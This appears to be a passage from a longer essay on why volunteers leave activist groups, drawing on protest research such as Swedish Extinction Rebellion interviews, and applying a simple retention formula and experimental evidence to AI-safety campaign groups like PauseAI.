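The most useful recent evidence on why committed people leave comes from Extinction Rebellion, a climate group that uses peaceful law-breaking and spread to 79 countries within three years of its founding in 2018. Eklöf, Vestergren and colleagues interviewed 13 current and 13 former activists from its Swedish branch for *Remaining in or leaving climate activism* (2025). The former activists had been active for 1.4 years on average and the current ones for 2.5, but the gap is partly a result of selection, because the researchers only accepted current activists with at least a year's involvement.

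Some supporters left because they never found anything to do. One of them could not get an overview of the working groups, and their involvement "just fizzled out". Others left after quarrels about tactics, or because they felt harassed. A former activist said the founders had designed the organisation to attract many people within six months, without a system that could handle decisions and conflicts for years. Trained mediators arrived too late for at least one dispute.

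Exhausted activists said they found it hard to cut back because they felt guilty about dropping responsibilities and could find nobody to take them over. Some were enjoying themselves too much to notice their exhaustion. One already knew about activist burnout but ignored the signs while the work felt energizing. Activists often had trouble at home or in their jobs as well, and some stopped because the pandemic ended the meetings that had made the effort pleasant.

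Friendship helped people stay, but many of the former activists had good friends in the group and left anyway, because they had joined to change policy and no longer believed that the protests would do it. Eklöf and colleagues suggest that ties matter less to people who joined for results. Current activists had doubts too, but they had lowered or postponed their expectations. They counted it as progress when more people became worried, or pointed to past movements that struggled for decades before a sudden change.

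That way of thinking keeps people involved, but it could also keep them working on something useless. A chapter that redefines success every time it fails can keep its members without ever changing its tactics. Some of the sceptics may have done more for the climate by leaving, and three of the 13 had moved into party politics or journalism.

The study is based on interviews with 26 people, many found through acquaintances, so it can suggest reasons for leaving but can't show how common each one is. Extinction Rebellion's activists also dealt with police and with relatives who disapproved of road blockades. Most PauseAI volunteers face milder pressures, so conflict with outsiders should wear them down less.

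### After a surge

AI groups hope an alarming event will bring them the kind of growth Extinction Rebellion had early on. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *After Protest* (2019), a collection of studies from ten countries, mass protests usually disperse after a while, and participants then have to decide whether to redouble their efforts, change tactics, take up another issue or stop.

In the United States, Indivisible started in December 2016 as an online guide to pressing members of Congress, written by former congressional staff. Within months, about 6,000 local groups had registered. Registering meant filling in a form, so the number is closer to a petition total than to a count of groups that met. Leah Gose and Theda Skocpol found in *Resist, Persist, and Transform* (2019) that members of such groups were mostly college-educated white women in middle age or older, many of whom probably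 had more control over their evenings than parents of small children. It is unclear how many of the 6,000 groups lasted, but enough of the network survived for Indivisible to help organise the No Kings demonstrations of 2025, which drew millions of people. Reviving old groups was presumably easier than founding as many new ones.

Studies of who stays active after a surge in protest tend to miss the people who drop out. In *Sustained protest activism and protest cycles*, Walgrave, Botetzagias and colleagues (2006) surveyed demonstrators against the Iraq war in Belgium, Greece and Japan in 2003 and again in 2004, when the crowds had dwindled and the cause looked lost. They could compare returning protesters with newcomers, but they couldn't survey people who had stopped coming. PauseAI would have the same problem if it handed out questionnaires at its next march.

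*Political Engagement Trajectories of Youth Activists Following Recruitment into High-Intensity Mobilisation* found that young people with little earlier experience kept up their activism long after an occupation, while the more experienced cut back. PauseAI UK says that a large fraction of its members had never done any grassroots advocacy before, and sees this as a strength because it makes the group look less like the usual protesters. Their inexperience may also help with retention, though a single occupation is thin evidence for that.

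### How many active people a group can keep

A simple formula shows how recruitment and loss combine. Let d be the share of active people who stop each month. Then

next month's actives = (1 − d) × this month's actives + new actives

The number grows until monthly losses equal monthly gains, and it settles at

new actives ÷ d

PauseAI gets about 200 applicants a month. If 20% became active, the group would gain 40 active members a month. Its active membership would level off at 400 if 10% of active members stopped each month, or at 800 if 5% did. These percentages are invented because no AI group has published the real figures.

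Halving the loss thus has the same eventual effect as doubling recruitment, but it takes much longer. Starting with no active people, the formula gives these numbers:

| Each month | After 1 year | After 3 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 join, 10% leave | 287 | 391 | 400 |
| 40 join, 5% leave | 368 | 674 | 800 |
| 80 join, 10% leave | 574 | 782 | 800 |

Someone who expects the decisive year to be 2027 should therefore put recruitment first. If that year is at least three years away, retention matters nearly as much, and it probably takes less of an organizer's time, since people who stay don't need a new introduction.

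The formula assumes everyone is equally likely to leave, but newcomers are almost certainly more likely to. Suppose half of each month's 40 newcomers leave after one month and the rest stay for 20 months on average. The average stay is then 10.5 months, and the group settles at 420. If only a quarter left after one month, with the rest still staying 20 months on average, the average stay would rise to 15.25 months and the group to 610. The formula also leaves out people who return. If five former volunteers came back each month, the group of 400 would grow to 450.

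There may be almost no new recruits between incidents. Without any, a group of 400 active supporters that loses 10% a month shrinks to about 290 after three months and 113 after a year.

### Despair, and other troubles of this cause

After the events of 2026, a year without a striking incident looks unlikely, so fatigue from repeated alarms may now be a bigger danger than long quiet periods. But quiet periods could return, and a chapter that meets only after bad news would then have no reason to meet.

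A group's message can drive supporters away. Klandermans says that anger moves people to protest and fear makes them hold back. In a study of migrants that he worked on, people who felt able to change things were angrier and less afraid. Supporters who conclude that everyone will die and that nothing can prevent it have good reason to drop out. Groups that believe the danger is that great can't honestly play it down, but they can be as specific about what last month's letters achieved as they are about the danger.

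Belief in a short deadline also encourages people to work at a pace they can't keep up. Some former Extinction Rebellion activists had joined expecting a brief, intense effort, while those still active limited their hours because they expected to campaign for decades. A short, intense effort can still make sense. Someone who gives 20 hours a week and quits after 1.4 years has given about 1,450 hours, and someone who gives five hours a week needs more than five and a half years to match that. The first volunteer will have done more if the important decisions come within a year or so, but if they come later, that volunteer may have left just when people who know the local lawmakers are most needed. Chapters can't know when the decisions will come, so a mix of both kinds of volunteer seems sensible, provided the short-term ones aren't the only people with access to the chapter's accounts.

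Victories are also hard to see. The Dutch government approved the missiles days after the petition closed, and for the next two years a volunteer who quit that November would have seemed right. Then, in December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap this class of missile, and none ever reached Woensdrecht. Historians disagree about how much the protests had to do with it. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans single out persistent participation as a paradox for future research, and the Dutch case shows why, because even activists who are having an effect may see no sign of it for long stretches. Eklöf and colleagues cite a study by Cohen-Eick and others that followed activists over time and found they were more likely to stay if they felt that change was near and weren't exhausted. Supporters will seldom feel that an AI treaty is near, but they might feel that a representative's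 first co-sponsorship is.

Disagreement over the demand, such as whether to press for a treaty or a licensing bill, may be the largest cause of losses that emails can't repair. The project described on Grantome started from the idea that a popular cause can lose support as it becomes politicized. If the parties in Congress take opposite sides on AI in 2027, some signers will disagree with their own party, and they would find it easier to stay in a group with officers and speakers from both parties.

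### What keeps people

The evidence is strongest for personal contact, because Han's phone experiment and the study of Hong Kong marchers both assigned people at random, as few other retention studies do. But each measured only one later event, and the Swedish interviews suggest that enjoying the company of other members won't keep people who think the work is pointless. PauseAI UK credits its social events with keeping people involved "for months and years", but gives no figures.

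There is good experimental evidence that clear tasks reduce nonconversion. Before the 2008 Pennsylvania primary, David Nickerson and Todd Rogers had callers ask some voters when they would vote, where they would be coming from and what they would do beforehand. This raised turnout by about four percentage points among those reached, while an ordinary call urging people to vote had no clear effect. An organizer could likewise end a call by asking when the volunteer will write the letter. PauseAI UK's new platform, Catalyse, offers volunteers a set of actions and a path to larger projects. This might help people like the Swede who never found a place, and it would help more if someone also asked them which evening they were free.

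Less evidence supports reporting results to supporters, but one experiment found a large effect. Adam Grant (2007) arranged for a few dozen paid callers at a university fundraising centre to spend several minutes with a student whose scholarship their calls had helped to fund. A month later they were spending more than twice as long on the phone and raising far more money, while callers who had not met the student showed no such change. Volunteers may respond differently from paid staff, but a chapter could easily invite a sympathetic aide to its monthly meeting to explain what happened to members' letters. That would be more convincing than a newsletter item about the campaign's momentum.

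The evidence for breaks comes almost entirely from interviews. Current Extinction Rebellion activists valued starting each meeting with a round in which people said how they were and could admit to having taken on too much. In *Persistent Pacifism*, Wehr and Downton (1998) interviewed thirty long-term peace activists about how they sustained their commitment. Neither these interviews nor the Swedish ones can show that breaks keep people, because those who quit may have rested just as much. A round also takes up a fifth of a one-hour meeting if twelve people speak for a minute each, and Sierra Club leaders gave more time where meetings took up less of it.

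Leaders also need someone to cover for them when they take a break. Klandermans notes that long-term activists know most sympathisers are free riding on their work, and carry on because they think nobody else will do it. Telling them to rest won't help unless someone else has agreed to run the next two meetings. If the organizer names a deputy in January and has that person run every third meeting, the leader can go away in June without guilt.

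Re-engagement emails are the cheapest remedy and the least tested. The group asks lapsed subscribers whether they still want to hear from it and stops writing to those who don't answer. This improves delivery to everyone else. It also raises the response rate without producing any more letters to lawmakers. If 1,000 of 50,000 subscribers act on each email and the group deletes 25,000 silent addresses, the rate doubles from 2% to 4%. Before deleting anyone, the group could test phone calls, a better approach for people who once did more than sign. It could take 270 lapsed volunteers, phone a random half to ask what they thought of their time in the group, and count how many in each half come to a meeting in the next three months. If the calls raised that share from 1% to 8%, a test of this size would usually detect it.
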